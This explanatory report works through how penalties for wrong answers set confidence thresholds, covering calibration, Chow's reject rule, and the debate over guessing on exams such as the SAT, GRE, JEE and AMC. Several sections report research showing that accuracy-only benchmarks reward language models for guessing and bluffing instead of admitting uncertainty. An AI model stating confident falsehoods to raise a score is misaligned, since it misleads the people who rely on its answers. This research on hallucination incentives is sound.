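# Penalties for wrong answers and the confidence thresholds they imply

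## How a penalty for wrong answers sets a confidence threshold

Some tests take points away for wrong answers, a practice known as negative marking. A correct answer usually earns one point, a blank earns nothing and an error loses points, so a person with no idea of the answer gains little or nothing by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance examinations, the American Mathematics Competitions and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE among the tests that have penalised errors or, equivalently, given partial credit for a blank.

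Penalising wrong answers now matters outside schools too. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Most benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers) used to rank these models count only correct answers, so a model that outputs "I don't know" scores no better than one that makes something up. Kalai, Nachum and their co-authors, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, therefore want benchmarks to penalise errors.

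People disagree about how large the penalty for a wrong answer should be. Some want none, while others want one fixed penalty for everybody, a penalty stated in the question, or a level of caution that each user picks. Under all of these views, the same arithmetic relates the size of the penalty to how sure a test-taker must be for answering to raise the expected score. "Test-taker" here means either a person taking an exam or a language model on a benchmark.

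### From the penalty to the threshold

Let c be the penalty, meaning the points a wrong answer loses when a correct one earns 1 and a blank earns 0. Let q be the test-taker's confidence, its probability that its answer is correct. An answer then earns 1 with probability q and loses c with probability 1 − q, so its expected score (the average over many questions of the same kind) is

q − c(1 − q) = (1 + c)q − c

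Leaving the question blank or saying "I don't know", which the literature calls abstaining, earns exactly 0. Answering is therefore the better choice only when the expression above is positive, and that happens when

q > c/(1 + c)

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. Solving for c gives the penalty that produces a desired threshold, c = t/(1 − t). Papers on language models often write L or λ for the penalty and p for the threshold.

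In the second formula, where t is the probability of being right, t/(1 − t) is the odds of being right, so the penalty equals the odds at which an answer breaks even. With a penalty of 3, a test-taker should answer when the odds of being right are better than 3 to 1.

| Penalty c | Threshold t | Break-even odds of being right | Expected score of an answer with q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none needed | +0.5 |
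| 1/4 | 0.2 | 1 to 4 | +0.375 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 1 to 3 | +0.333 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3 to 1 | −1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 9 to 1 | −4 |

The fractions in the second and third rows are the deductions that formula scoring, the traditional correction for guessing, uses for questions with five and four options. In both rows, the threshold equals the chance that a blind guess is right. At c = 0, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank.

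The penalty must rise much faster than the threshold it sets. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 takes two extra points of penalty, raising it from 0.75 to 0.9 takes six more, and a threshold of 0.99 needs a penalty of 99. No finite penalty requires complete certainty. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) treat this growth as a practical obstacle when they train a model with such scores.

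The same authors put t/(1 − t) in place of c and get a tidier form of the expected score:

(q − t)/(1 − t)

This form makes it easy to see how many points a bad decision loses. Under a penalty of 3, the threshold is 0.75. A test-taker who answers at a confidence of 0.7 loses 0.2 points on average, and one who answers at 0.25 loses 2 points. The loss grows with the distance below the threshold, and it grows faster when the threshold is higher.

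The 2025 preprint suggests three confidence thresholds with matching penalties, but it misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. Its own formula gives 3, which is the figure in the version *Nature* published in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. If instructions paired a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, a test-taker who was 70 per cent sure would be told to abstain, even though answering would gain 0.1 points on average.

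### Four questions under three penalties

Suppose a student has an answer in mind for each of four questions, and her confidence in those answers is 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.25. The table shows the expected score for each answer under three different penalties.

| Her confidence | c = 1/4 (t = 0.2) | c = 1 (t = 0.5) | c = 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.875 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| 0.6 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
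| 0.4 | +0.25 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 0.25 | +0.0625 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Answers she should give | all four | the top two | the top one |
| Expected total if she does | 1.69 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Expected total if she answers everything | 1.69 | 0.3 | −3.4 |

Her knowledge is the same in every column, and only the penalty changes. Under the mild penalty she should answer all four questions, even the one she probably has wrong. Under the harsh penalty she should leave three of them blank. If she answers all four despite the penalty of 3, her expected score is 3.4 points lower than if she left them all blank.

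In the example, raising the threshold lowers her coverage, the share of questions she answers, from 100 per cent to 50 and then 25. Her accuracy among answered questions rises from about 54 per cent to 75 and then 90. The average score per question equals coverage × (accuracy among answered questions − t)/(1 − t). With c = 1, she averages 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.25 per question, or 1 point over the four. A test-taker whose accuracy among answered questions equals the threshold therefore scores zero, however many questions it answers.

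### Other payoffs, and credit for abstaining

Not every test uses 1, 0 and a deduction. Let r be the points for a correct answer, a the points for abstaining and w the points for a wrong answer. Answering pays when rq + w(1 − q) is larger than a. As long as r is larger than w, this rearranges to q > t with

t = (a − w)/(r − w)

The numerator is how much more a blank scores than an error, and the denominator is how much more a correct answer scores than an error. Setting r = 1, a = 0 and w = −c gives c/(1 + c) again. An exam that gives 4 for a correct answer, 0 for a blank and −1 for an error has a threshold of 0.2. One that gives 6, 1.5 and 0 has a threshold of 0.25, even though it never deducts points.

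The confidence threshold depends only on the relative spacing of the three payoffs. Kalai and colleagues point out in the *Nature* paper that OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks the outcomes, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify the spacing. Every threshold strictly between 0 and 1 is consistent with that ranking.

A test can replace the penalty with a reward for abstaining, because only the relative spacing of the scores matters. If a correct answer scores 1, a blank t and an error 0, the general formula gives a threshold of (t − 0)/(1 − 0) = t. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t recovers the original scheme, in which a correct answer scores (1 − t)/(1 − t) = 1, a blank scores 0 and an error scores −t/(1 − t) = −c. Adding a constant to every score and multiplying by a positive number never changes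 which choice has the higher expected score, so the best decisions are the same under both schemes.

If each blank earns 0.75 points, the student averages 0.9 + 3 × 0.75 = 3.15 points by answering only the question she is most confident about, 3 by leaving all four blank, and 2.15 by answering all four. Subtracting 3 from each total and dividing by 0.25 gives 0.6, 0 and −3.4, the same as her average scores under the penalty of 3.

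Kalai and colleagues use the abstention credit in their main experiment because they find the incentive simpler to understand: if a blank earns 75 per cent of the credit, one should guess only when more than 75 per cent sure. Work by He and colleagues rescales the payoffs for a different reason. It multiplies all three by a positive factor that shrinks as the threshold rises, which keeps large penalties from dominating training without changing the best decision on any question.

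The credit and penalty schemes rank test-takers identically if every question in a test has the same threshold. If thresholds differ between questions, the rankings may differ too, because converting from credit to penalty divides by 1 − t. This multiplies the gaps between a question's possible scores by 10 at t = 0.9 but only by 2 at t = 0.5. The conversion doesn't change when it is best to answer a given question, but a benchmark that mixes thresholds and adds up the points gives far more weight to its high-threshold questions when it uses penalties.

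### Calibration

The rule compares a threshold with a test-taker's confidence, so it works well only if that confidence is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the test-taker is right. Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with a weather forecaster, following a 1982 paper by the statistician A. P. Dawid. At a minimum, the average forecast should match the share of days with rain. A stronger condition is that the two match on the days when the forecast was above some level t. Dawid's condition is stricter still and requires that, for every t, it rain on about a fraction t of the days when the forecast was t.

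A calibrated test-taker that follows the threshold rule is guaranteed an accuracy above t on the questions it answers. It answers only when its confidence exceeds t, and its confidence on each question equals its chance of being right, so its accuracy on those questions is an average of numbers that all exceed t. He and colleagues state this result for language models, but as a description of idealised behaviour rather than an empirical guarantee, since a trained model may not follow the rule exactly and its confidence may be inaccurate.

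Meeting the accuracy target does not guarantee that someone has followed the rule. Suppose the student with four questions faces the penalty of 3 and answers the two she is surest of, at 0.9 and 0.6. Her expected accuracy is 75 per cent, exactly the target, but she should have left the second question blank, and her expected loss on it cancels her expected gain on the first. She could also meet the target by answering far too few questions. Accuracy among answered questions is weak evidence that someone has followed the rule, so coverage needs to be checked as well. He and colleagues therefore ask for both accuracy of at least t and an answer whenever the expected reward of answering is positive.

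Calibration also differs from knowledge. Imagine a second student who would get just as many of the four questions right on average but cannot tell which ones she knows. If her confidence on each is about 0.54, the average of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.25, she is perfectly calibrated. With c = 1 she answers all four and expects 0.3 points, against 1.0 for her classmate, and with c = 3 she leaves everything blank and scores 0. With c = 1/4, both students answer everything and expect the same score. A test-taker's score under a penalty therefore depends on both how much it knows and how well it separates what it knows from what it doesn't.

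Kalai and colleagues give a related, extreme example of a model that gives only wrong answers and attaches 0 per cent confidence to each. It has no calibration error, yet it gives the user a wrong answer every time. Under the threshold rule, it would have abstained. Their 2025 preprint therefore proposes judging the model's behaviour directly, which it calls behavioural calibration. The model reports no confidence number, but answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. (The preprint's own sentence has the model output "I don't know" when its chance of being correct is *greater* than the target, but the surrounding text makes clear that the reverse is intended.) An auditor can check for behavioural calibration by comparing accuracy and error rates across several thresholds.

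### Chow's reject rule

Engineers worked out the same rule in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. In the system that C. K. Chow (1957) described, a read head scanned a character and produced an electrical signal, which the machine used to either identify the character or reject it. Rejection corresponds to leaving an exam question blank. Chow treated the problem as statistical inference. He assigned weights to the different errors, to rejection and to correct recognition, and looked for the system with the lowest expected risk. He also considered minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate.

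Highleyman (1962), who credits Chow with the general solution, reports that minimising the expected loss is equivalent to minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate if every misread character carries the same loss, every rejection carries a smaller fixed loss and a correct reading carries none. If a misreading loses 4 points and a rejection loses 1, then r = 0, a = −1 and w = −4, and the payoff formula gives a threshold of (−1 + 4)/(0 + 4) = 0.75. Adding one point to each payoff gives 1, 0 and −3, the payoffs of an exam with a penalty of 3.

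Chow's rule is to find the most probable character given the signal, accept it if its probability is high enough, and otherwise reject. Writers on pattern recognition often state the cut-off as the largest tolerable chance of error, which is 1 − t in this report's notation.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that there is a general relation by which the error rate can be calculated directly from the rejection rates. Raising the threshold slightly above t removes the cases with a confidence of about t, and a fraction 1 − t of those would have been errors. Adding up these errors across thresholds gives the whole error curve. In the student's case, moving the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 removes the answers at 0.4 and 0.25, which account for 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.35 of the 1.85 expected errors. In principle, then, an examiner who knows only how quickly a calibrated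 test-taker's blanks increase as the penalty rises can work out the test-taker's error rate without marking any answers. If the error rate on the marked papers differs from that figure, the confidences were off or the test-taker did not follow the rule.

### What the rule takes for granted

The derivation assumes that the test-taker knows its own confidence, that it maximises its expected score, and that the score reflects how harmful errors are. Each assumption can fail for both people and language models.

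A student who feels 90 per cent sure but is right only 60 per cent of the time will answer under a penalty of 3, expecting to gain 0.6 points per question but losing 0.6 on average. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, from 2000, showed that in pattern recognition, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class of object and reported better results on the classification of remote-sensing images. The 2025 preprint reprints OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict text. According to the preprint, later training can make calibration worse.

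Maximising the expected score makes sense over hundreds of questions, but less obviously over a few. With c = 1, answering the question at 0.6 gains 0.2 points on average, but the student has a 40 per cent chance of losing a point. She may leave it blank if she is risk-averse, meaning that she prefers a certain score to a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average. But if she needs 3 points from the four questions to pass, she cannot pass by answering only the two that the rule recommends. Answering the question at 0.4 as well gives her a chance of about 22 per cent.

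Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing the capacity limit of an elevator does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym, and that overstating the limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student revise. A penalty of 1 for every error sets the confidence threshold at 50 per cent in all these cases, which they consider better than no penalty but not appropriate everywhere. They also call the division of responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining deliberately simple, since it has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess". In the preprint, they write that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely real-world harm, but they set the idea aside as impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user.

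## The case for counting only correct answers

The simplest way to score a test is to count the correct answers. A blank and an error both earn 0, so the penalty c is 0, the threshold t is 0, and a test-taker should answer every question, even by guessing blindly. Testing specialists call this number-right or rights-only scoring. Its defenders accept that it rewards lucky guesses. They argue that a penalty doesn't remove the luck, and that it makes the score depend on a person's willingness to take a chance, which the exam isn't meant to measure.

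### Why a blank never helps

Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, use decision theory to argue for counting only correct answers. They argue against formula scoring, which deducts 1/(k − 1) points for a wrong answer on a question with k options, so that a blind guess and a blank have the same expected score. Test-makers typically add instructions that discourage guessing.

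Suppose first that the test-taker is rational and wants the highest expected score. The confidence threshold under this penalty is 1/k. Her probabilities for the k options add up to 1, so they average 1/k, and the option she thinks most likely has a probability of at least 1/k. If she picks it, her expected score is at least 0, and it is exactly 0 only when all the options look equally likely to her. If she gives four options probabilities of 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24, picking the first still gains 0.28 − 0.72/3 = 0.04 points on average. It follows from the scoring formula alone that answering is never worse in expectation than omitting.

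If everybody reasons this way, nobody leaves a blank and the penalty stops mattering. On a test of N questions, someone with R right answers has N − R wrong ones, so the formula score is

R − (N − R)/(k − 1) = (kR − N)/(k − 1)

When test-takers answer every question, their penalized scores rise in a straight line with the number of right answers. On 40 four-option questions, with a third of a point deducted for each wrong answer, 25 right answers give 20 points and 28 give 24. The totals are lower than under number-right scoring, but the test-takers rank in the same order.

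Frary's *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (1988) extends the result to tests with blank answers. If people omit only the questions on which they can't rule out a single option, and have average luck when they guess, their formula scores are still a straight-line function of the number-right scores they would have earned by answering everything. This is because a blind guess is worth 1/k of a point on average under number-right scoring, and the equation above turns 1/k into 0, the score for a blank. Frary concludes that formula scoring can't reveal anything basically different from number-right scoring about a person's ability.

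In *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2004) call formula scoring "irrational" and present it as a case of highly intelligent professionals keeping a practice when a better one is available.

### Instructions that fit real people

Real test-takers misjudge how likely they are to be right, and many want something other than the highest average score. Budescu and Bar-Hillel find it very hard to write adequate formula-scoring instructions for such people. They think even advising test-takers to answer when they have partial knowledge is problematic, though generally beneficial.

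According to Frary, test-makers for years told examinees not to guess if they were unsure. Frederick Davis, a specialist in educational measurement, objected in 1967 that people who ignored this instruction would tend to outscore equally able people who obeyed it. He proposed telling examinees to answer whenever they could rule out an option or had a hunch, but said it was better to omit a question than to guess wildly.

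Davis's wording is an improvement, but neither half is quite right. Omitting a question is no better than guessing wildly, because both have the same expected score. The advice about ruling out options can also backfire. A student who firmly believes that the correct option is wrong will cross it out, guess among the other three and lose a third of a point every time. A timid student with the same false belief may omit the question and lose nothing. Accurate advice would be to trust partial knowledge except where it is mistaken, but students can't tell where that is.

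In three sentences, Frary's model instructions for number-right scoring state that the score is the number of correct answers, that wrong answers lose nothing, and that examinees should therefore answer every question, guessing if necessary. This is good advice for everyone because an answer can raise the score but never lower it. It holds for a student who wants the highest average, one who only wants to pass, and one who hates risk. It also holds for an overconfident student, since misjudging her own knowledge doesn't affect whether she should answer. Budescu and Bar-Hillel endorse number-right scoring because it discourages omissions and is robust to differences in motivation, poor judgement of uncertainty and the quirks of individual questions.

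### Fairness to cautious people

One of Frary's exercises shows how much temperament can affect scores under a penalty. A test has 24 questions with five options each, and on every question the examinee can rule out two options. If she guesses among the remaining three, she should get 8 right and 16 wrong, for a formula score of 8 − 16/4 = 4. A second student who has the same knowledge but is too cautious to guess scores 0. Under number-right scoring, both should answer every question, and both can expect to score 8.

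Timidity is only one cause of such losses. Frary cites surveys in which some examinees wrongly believed that random guessing would lower their formula scores. Others may spend so long deciding whether they know enough to answer that they run out of time, while less deliberate people with the same knowledge reach more questions. Studies conflict on how common harmful omission is, but Frary insists that anyone who wants to use formula scoring must consider the harm to these people.

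The fairness argument is weaker if people leave questions blank, because their attitude to risk then still affects their scores. Grandy (1987), in *Characteristics of Examinees Who Leave Questions Unanswered on the GRE General Test*, studied people who did this in October 1984 even though the instructions said there was no penalty and told them to guess. Such people lose more under number-right scoring than under a penalty. If the cautious student in Frary's exercise still leaves all 24 questions blank, she falls 8 points behind her bolder classmate under number-right scoring, instead of 4 with the penalty.

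Universal guessing also lets more luck into the scores. Two students who guess on 20 four-option questions they know nothing about can each expect 5 right answers, but their scores would commonly differ by three points. If both left the questions blank, there would be no gap. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, described an assumption about how people guess under which formula scoring is clearly superior, and called for studies to test it. A Paris School of Economics summary of the working paper *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* reports that encouraging everyone to answer is efficient only on very long tests, with more than about 80 questions in the simulations. The same summary reports similar measurement errors for the two methods, and Frary describes the empirical differences as generally minimal. Since neither method is much more precise, clear instructions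 and fairness are better reasons for choosing number-right scoring.

### Three American exams drop the penalty

The Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), which American universities use in graduate admissions, came first. Wild, Swinton and Wallmark (1982), in *A Summary of the Research Leading to the Revision of the Format*, report that the GRE Board and two of its committees compared formula scoring with rights-only scoring in April 1980. Formula scoring had slightly less random error, but with rights-only scoring examinees would know the best strategy. The Board preferred rights-only scoring, provided that the change didn't affect the meaning of reported scores, and early results from an SAT study suggested that any such effect would be small. The GRE Aptitude Test switched to rights-only scoring in October 1981.

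The Board kept the penalty for its Advanced Tests in particular subjects. One argument was that these tests cover so many undergraduate courses that nobody would have studied everything in them, so there was reason to discourage random guesses. The Board also had unanswered technical questions, and the future of some Advanced Tests was in doubt.

The Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which high-school students take at the end of college-level courses, followed in May 2011 by adopting rights scoring, which counts only correct answers (College Board, 2010). Diamond Bar High School's *Changes In Advanced Placement Exams Announced* reproduces an announcement that gives an administrative reason for the change. The programme needed more versions of each exam for test-takers around the world, and rights scoring would simplify the work of keeping the versions equally difficult. The announcement describes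 both scoring methods as valid and contains no argument about fairness to cautious students.

The SAT, the College Board's main college-entrance exam, was the last of the three. It used to deduct a quarter of a point for each error, according to Business Insider's *The Entire Strategy For Scoring High On The SAT Just Changed*. The College Board announced in March 2014 that it would end the penalty in 2016. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SAT overhaul to make essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers* (2014), officials wanted the redesigned exam to match schoolwork more closely and to reduce any advantage from expensive private tutoring. Education Week (2014) reported that the scoring change itself was meant to make the test more straightforward and remove "extraneous test-taking strategies".

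The GRE and SAT explanations resemble Budescu and Bar-Hillel's reasoning, since both treat knowing when to guess as a complication that a good exam doesn't need. The AP decision is weaker evidence for their view. It shows that a large testing programme thought it could drop the penalty without reducing validity, but the programme's motive was convenience.

### The same case for AI benchmarks

The same argument applies to language models. If a benchmark requires an answer to every question and counts the correct ones, the result measures how much a model knows. The benchmark can separately report how well the model recognises the limits of its knowledge. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from dozens of fields, does something like this, with accuracy as its main figure and a calibration error beside it. Requiring an answer to every question also preserves more information. If each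 answer comes with an honest confidence, anyone can work out afterwards what the model would have scored under any penalty. When a model responds "I don't know", there is no record of the answer it would have given.

An experiment by Kalai and colleagues supports part of this, although they criticize accuracy scores. They ran two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. In the first run, the models saw only the questions. In the second, the researchers also told them that only correct answers earned credit and that they should make their best guess.

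| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the first run, o4-mini got more answers right than GPT-5-mini only because it guessed more. GPT-5-mini was at the same disadvantage as a cautious student who leaves questions blank. Frary recommends clearly instructing human test-takers to answer, and when the models were given that instruction, both answered nearly everything and GPT-5-mini came out slightly ahead. Without the instruction, counting correct answers ranked the two models in the wrong order.

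In the second run, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions in every hundred than in the first, but gained only about 6 points of accuracy. If its other answers didn't change, about 9 per cent of the new ones were right. It had been right on about 43 per cent of the questions it chose to answer in the first run, so it had been skipping questions it was less likely to get right. With a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-5-mini would have scored −4.8 points per hundred questions in the first run, and o4-mini −56.2.

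### Guessing is always optimal

Critics and defenders of number-right scoring for AI agree that the best strategy under it is to always answer. Kalai and colleagues, who are among the critics, prove that abstaining is never the best choice when a grader marks every response right or wrong and gives abstentions 0. Their proof covers written answers as well as multiple choice.

The argument starts with a finite set of plausible responses to a question, including some abstentions. The grader gives at least one response a 1, but the test-taker may not know which. Whatever its beliefs about the individual responses, the test-taker must be certain that some response is correct. The probabilities it gives them must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a probability above zero. That response has an expected score above zero, while an abstention scores 0.

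When only correct answers count, a model with no idea of somebody's birthday can name a random date and expect 1/365 of a point, which is more than the zero it would get for "I don't know". Formula scoring would hardly change this, because with 365 possible answers it would deduct only 1/364 of a point for a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues note in the preprint that the result also applies to models with a search engine, since guessing still gives the best score whenever the search finds nothing reliable.

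They then checked how influential benchmarks treat an "I don't know". They looked at four leaderboards as they stood in June 2025, which together cover ten benchmarks. Two of them combine existing benchmarks. These are the Open LLM Leaderboard and the Capabilities leaderboard of HELM, a Stanford evaluation project. The other two are the leaderboards of SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

| Benchmark | Where it appears | How it is graded | Credit for "I don't know" |
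|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | HELM, Open LLM | Multiple choice | None |
| GPQA | HELM, Open LLM | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | HELM, Open LLM | Checks on whether a text follows instructions | Generally none |
| Omni-MATH | HELM | Match with a reference answer | None |
| WildBench | HELM | Ten-point scale, marked by language models | Minimal |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Open LLM | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
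| MATH, hardest level | Open LLM | Accuracy | None |
| MuSR | Open LLM | Accuracy | None |
| SWE-bench | Own leaderboard | Software fix right or wrong | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Own leaderboard | Accuracy | None |

Nine of the ten benchmarks give essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, may still score a bluff higher than an admission of uncertainty. Its scale gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, which could describe an "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair response that contains factual errors or hallucinations.

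The count in the *Nature* version of April 2026 still uses the June 2025 leaderboards, so it describes the field as it was then. The selection is also narrow. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of evaluations, and some accept "I don't know", including one on social bias in which that is the correct answer to many questions. Kalai and colleagues chose prominent leaderboards because those influence developers, and they note that Google and OpenAI publish results on many of the same benchmarks.

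### Measuring knowledge or training bluffers

Both sides accept that number-right scoring makes everyone guess. Budescu and Bar-Hillel count this in its favour, because scores then depend less on people's motives and their ability to judge their own uncertainty. Guessing also does little harm in an exam, because the marker already knows the correct answer and so a wrong one misleads no one.

Kalai and colleagues worry that scoring rules that favour guessing shape the models the public uses, because developers use benchmark scores to choose data, algorithms and finished models. In their preprint, they compare two hypothetical models that are otherwise similar. One signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, while the other always guesses when unsure. The second would score higher on most current benchmarks. Students also bluff in exams, but Kalai and colleagues argue that people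 learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, whereas developers judge language models mainly by exams.

A February 2026 test by Kalai and colleagues provides some direct evidence for this worry. As a simple safeguard, four leading models each answered SimpleQA questions twice, judged whether the two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. GPT-5's error rate fell from about 44 per cent to about 14, but its accuracy fell from 49 per cent to 42. The other three models also made fewer errors and lost accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard in every case.

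Defenders of accuracy can reply that developers should also look at a separate measure of caution. Kalai and colleagues doubt that such a measure will have enough influence, since hallucination benchmarks already exist and rarely appear on leaderboards. They also object to using calibration error as the measure, because a model that is always right but attaches 0 per cent confidence to every answer never hallucinates, yet has the worst possible calibration error.

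GPT-5-mini abstained on 63 per cent of the questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring and on under 2 per cent when told to guess, so its caution elsewhere didn't prevent it from taking an exam the way Budescu and Bar-Hillel recommend. A developer who selects models on a number-right benchmark favours models that guess when told to if the prompt includes that instruction, and models that guess all the time if it doesn't.

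## The case for one fixed penalty

An examiner who wants less guessing can take the same number of points off for every error. A fixed penalty gives every test-taker the same confidence threshold, and the marks still add up to a single total for ranking everyone. Many exams and some AI benchmarks work this way. Exam boards have traditionally based the penalty on the odds of a lucky guess, whereas benchmark designers base it on how bad they think an error is.

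### Where the traditional penalty comes from

Frary writes that when multiple-choice tests became common, many educators considered points won by guessing undeserved and complained that scores were higher than on comparable fill-in-the-blank tests. Formula scoring was introduced in response, on the assumption that an examinee either knows an answer or picks at random among all the options.

Suppose a student picks at random on G questions with k options each. On average she gets G/k right and G(k − 1)/k wrong, so there are k − 1 errors for every lucky answer. A marker who counts W errors can therefore estimate that she had W/(k − 1) lucky answers, and subtract them from the R answers she got right:

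formula score = R − W/(k − 1)

In one of Frary's examples, an examinee takes a test of 50 five-option questions, gets 25 right and 12 wrong, and leaves 13 blank. The formula gives a score of 25 − 12/4 = 22, on the assumption that the examinee guessed blindly on 15 questions and got 3 of them right.

The assumption is crude, since errors also come from misreading a question or believing something false. If this examinee knew all 25 right answers and made the 12 errors through false beliefs, the formula would still subtract 3 points for lucky guesses the examinee never made.

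The penalty is c = 1/(k − 1), so the confidence threshold is

t = c/(1 + c) = [1/(k − 1)]/[k/(k − 1)] = 1/k

This is exactly the chance that a blind guess is right. A student who correctly rules out m of the k options and picks at random among the rest has a confidence of 1/(k − m), and her expected score works out as

m/[(k − 1)(k − m)]

The result is zero when m is zero and positive as soon as she can rule out a single option.

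| Options ruled out | Expected score, four options (c = 1/3) | Expected score, five options (c = 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 4 | – | 1 |

Under formula scoring, leaving a question blank is never strictly better than answering it, which Budescu and Bar-Hillel count against the method. A defender can reply that the penalty gives the scale a sensible zero, since a person who knows nothing scores 0 on average, while partial knowledge still earns something. Applerouth's *The new SAT curve* describes what happened at the bottom of the scale when the SAT dropped its penalty and went from five options to four. A student who guessed randomly on the 48 multiple-choice questions in the new mathematics section could expect to get 25 per cent right, for 12 raw points, and would lose nothing for the errors. Formula scoring would have reduced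 that expected score to 12 − 36/3 = 0.

An examiner who wants students to leave some questions blank has to set the penalty above 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of options. With four options, a penalty of more than 1/2 puts the confidence threshold above one-third, so a student who can rule out only one option should leave the question blank.

### The thresholds of real exams

The penalty in India's JEE Main, an entrance exam for engineering colleges, is too small to discourage blind guessing. NDTV's *Joint Entrance Examination Mains 2026* (2026) lists 4 marks for a correct answer, 0 for a blank and −1 for an error, with four options per multiple-choice question. Dividing the marks by 4 gives a penalty of c = 1/4 and a confidence threshold of t = 0.2, which is below the 0.25 chance of guessing correctly. A blind guess earns 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 marks on average, so a candidate should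 never leave one of these questions blank. The exam would have to deduct 4/3 of a mark per error to bring that average down to zero.

A candidate who guessed blindly on all 60 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and mathematics would score 15 marks on average. The 2027 exam leaves the marks for right and wrong answers unchanged and has a maximum of 300, according to Careers360's *JEE Main 2027 Marking Scheme Explained by NTA* (2026).

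JEE Main also has five questions per subject that ask for a whole number without offering options. A wrong answer again loses 1 mark, so the threshold is still 0.2, but a blind guess is almost certain to be wrong. If every whole number from 0 to 99 were equally likely, a guess would lose 0.95 marks on average. The same penalty therefore encourages blind guessing on the multiple-choice questions and discourages it on the whole-number ones.

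GATE is an Indian exam used for admission to postgraduate engineering courses. IIT Kanpur's *Question Paper Pattern* states that a wrong answer loses 1/3 of a mark on a one-mark multiple-choice question and 2/3 on a two-mark question. The threshold is therefore 0.25 for both kinds, which equals the chance of guessing correctly among the four options that Careers360 reports. GATE has no penalty on questions that ask for a number or may have several correct options, so a candidate should attempt all of them. A single GATE paper therefore has two thresholds, 0.25 and 0.

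The old SAT deducted a quarter point for each wrong answer on five-option questions, which also put the threshold exactly at chance. Math with Bad Drawings' *The Lesson I Learned from Hating on the SAT's Guessing Policy* (2014) says the rule was meant to neutralise guessing rather than penalise it, and that the College Board labelled the rule "Complex Scoring" when dropping it.

The American Mathematics Competitions, a set of contests for school students, set the confidence threshold above chance without deducting points for errors. The cover of the *2015 AMC 12 A* (2015) lists 6 points for a correct answer, 1.5 for a blank and 0 for an error, with five options per question. The threshold is therefore 1.5/6 = 0.25, while a blind guess has a 0.2 chance of being right. A student who guesses blindly on all 25 questions expects 30 points, compared with 37.5 for leaving them all blank. Ruling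 out one option makes a guess worth the same as a blank, since 6/4 is 1.5, and ruling out two makes guessing better than leaving a blank.

The contests used to be stricter. In 2004 the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which organised them, gave 2.5 points for a blank, which implied a confidence threshold of about 0.42. Its manual asked teachers to explain to students before the contest that they should guess if they had narrowed a question down to two options, because a guess was then worth 3 points on average, but not if they had three left, because it was worth only 2. The manual also had teachers tell students to leave a question blank unless they were fairly sure. That advice is more cautious than the scoring, under which a student with an even chance of being right should answer.

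| Exam | Correct / blank / wrong | Options | Equivalent penalty c | Threshold t | Chance of a lucky guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEE Main, multiple choice | 4 / 0 / −1 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| GATE, one-mark multiple choice | 1 / 0 / −1/3 | 4 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Old SAT | 1 / 0 / −1/4 | 5 | 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AMC 12, 2015 | 6 / 1.5 / 0 | 5 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| AMC 12, 2004 | 6 / 2.5 / 0 | 5 | 5/7 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

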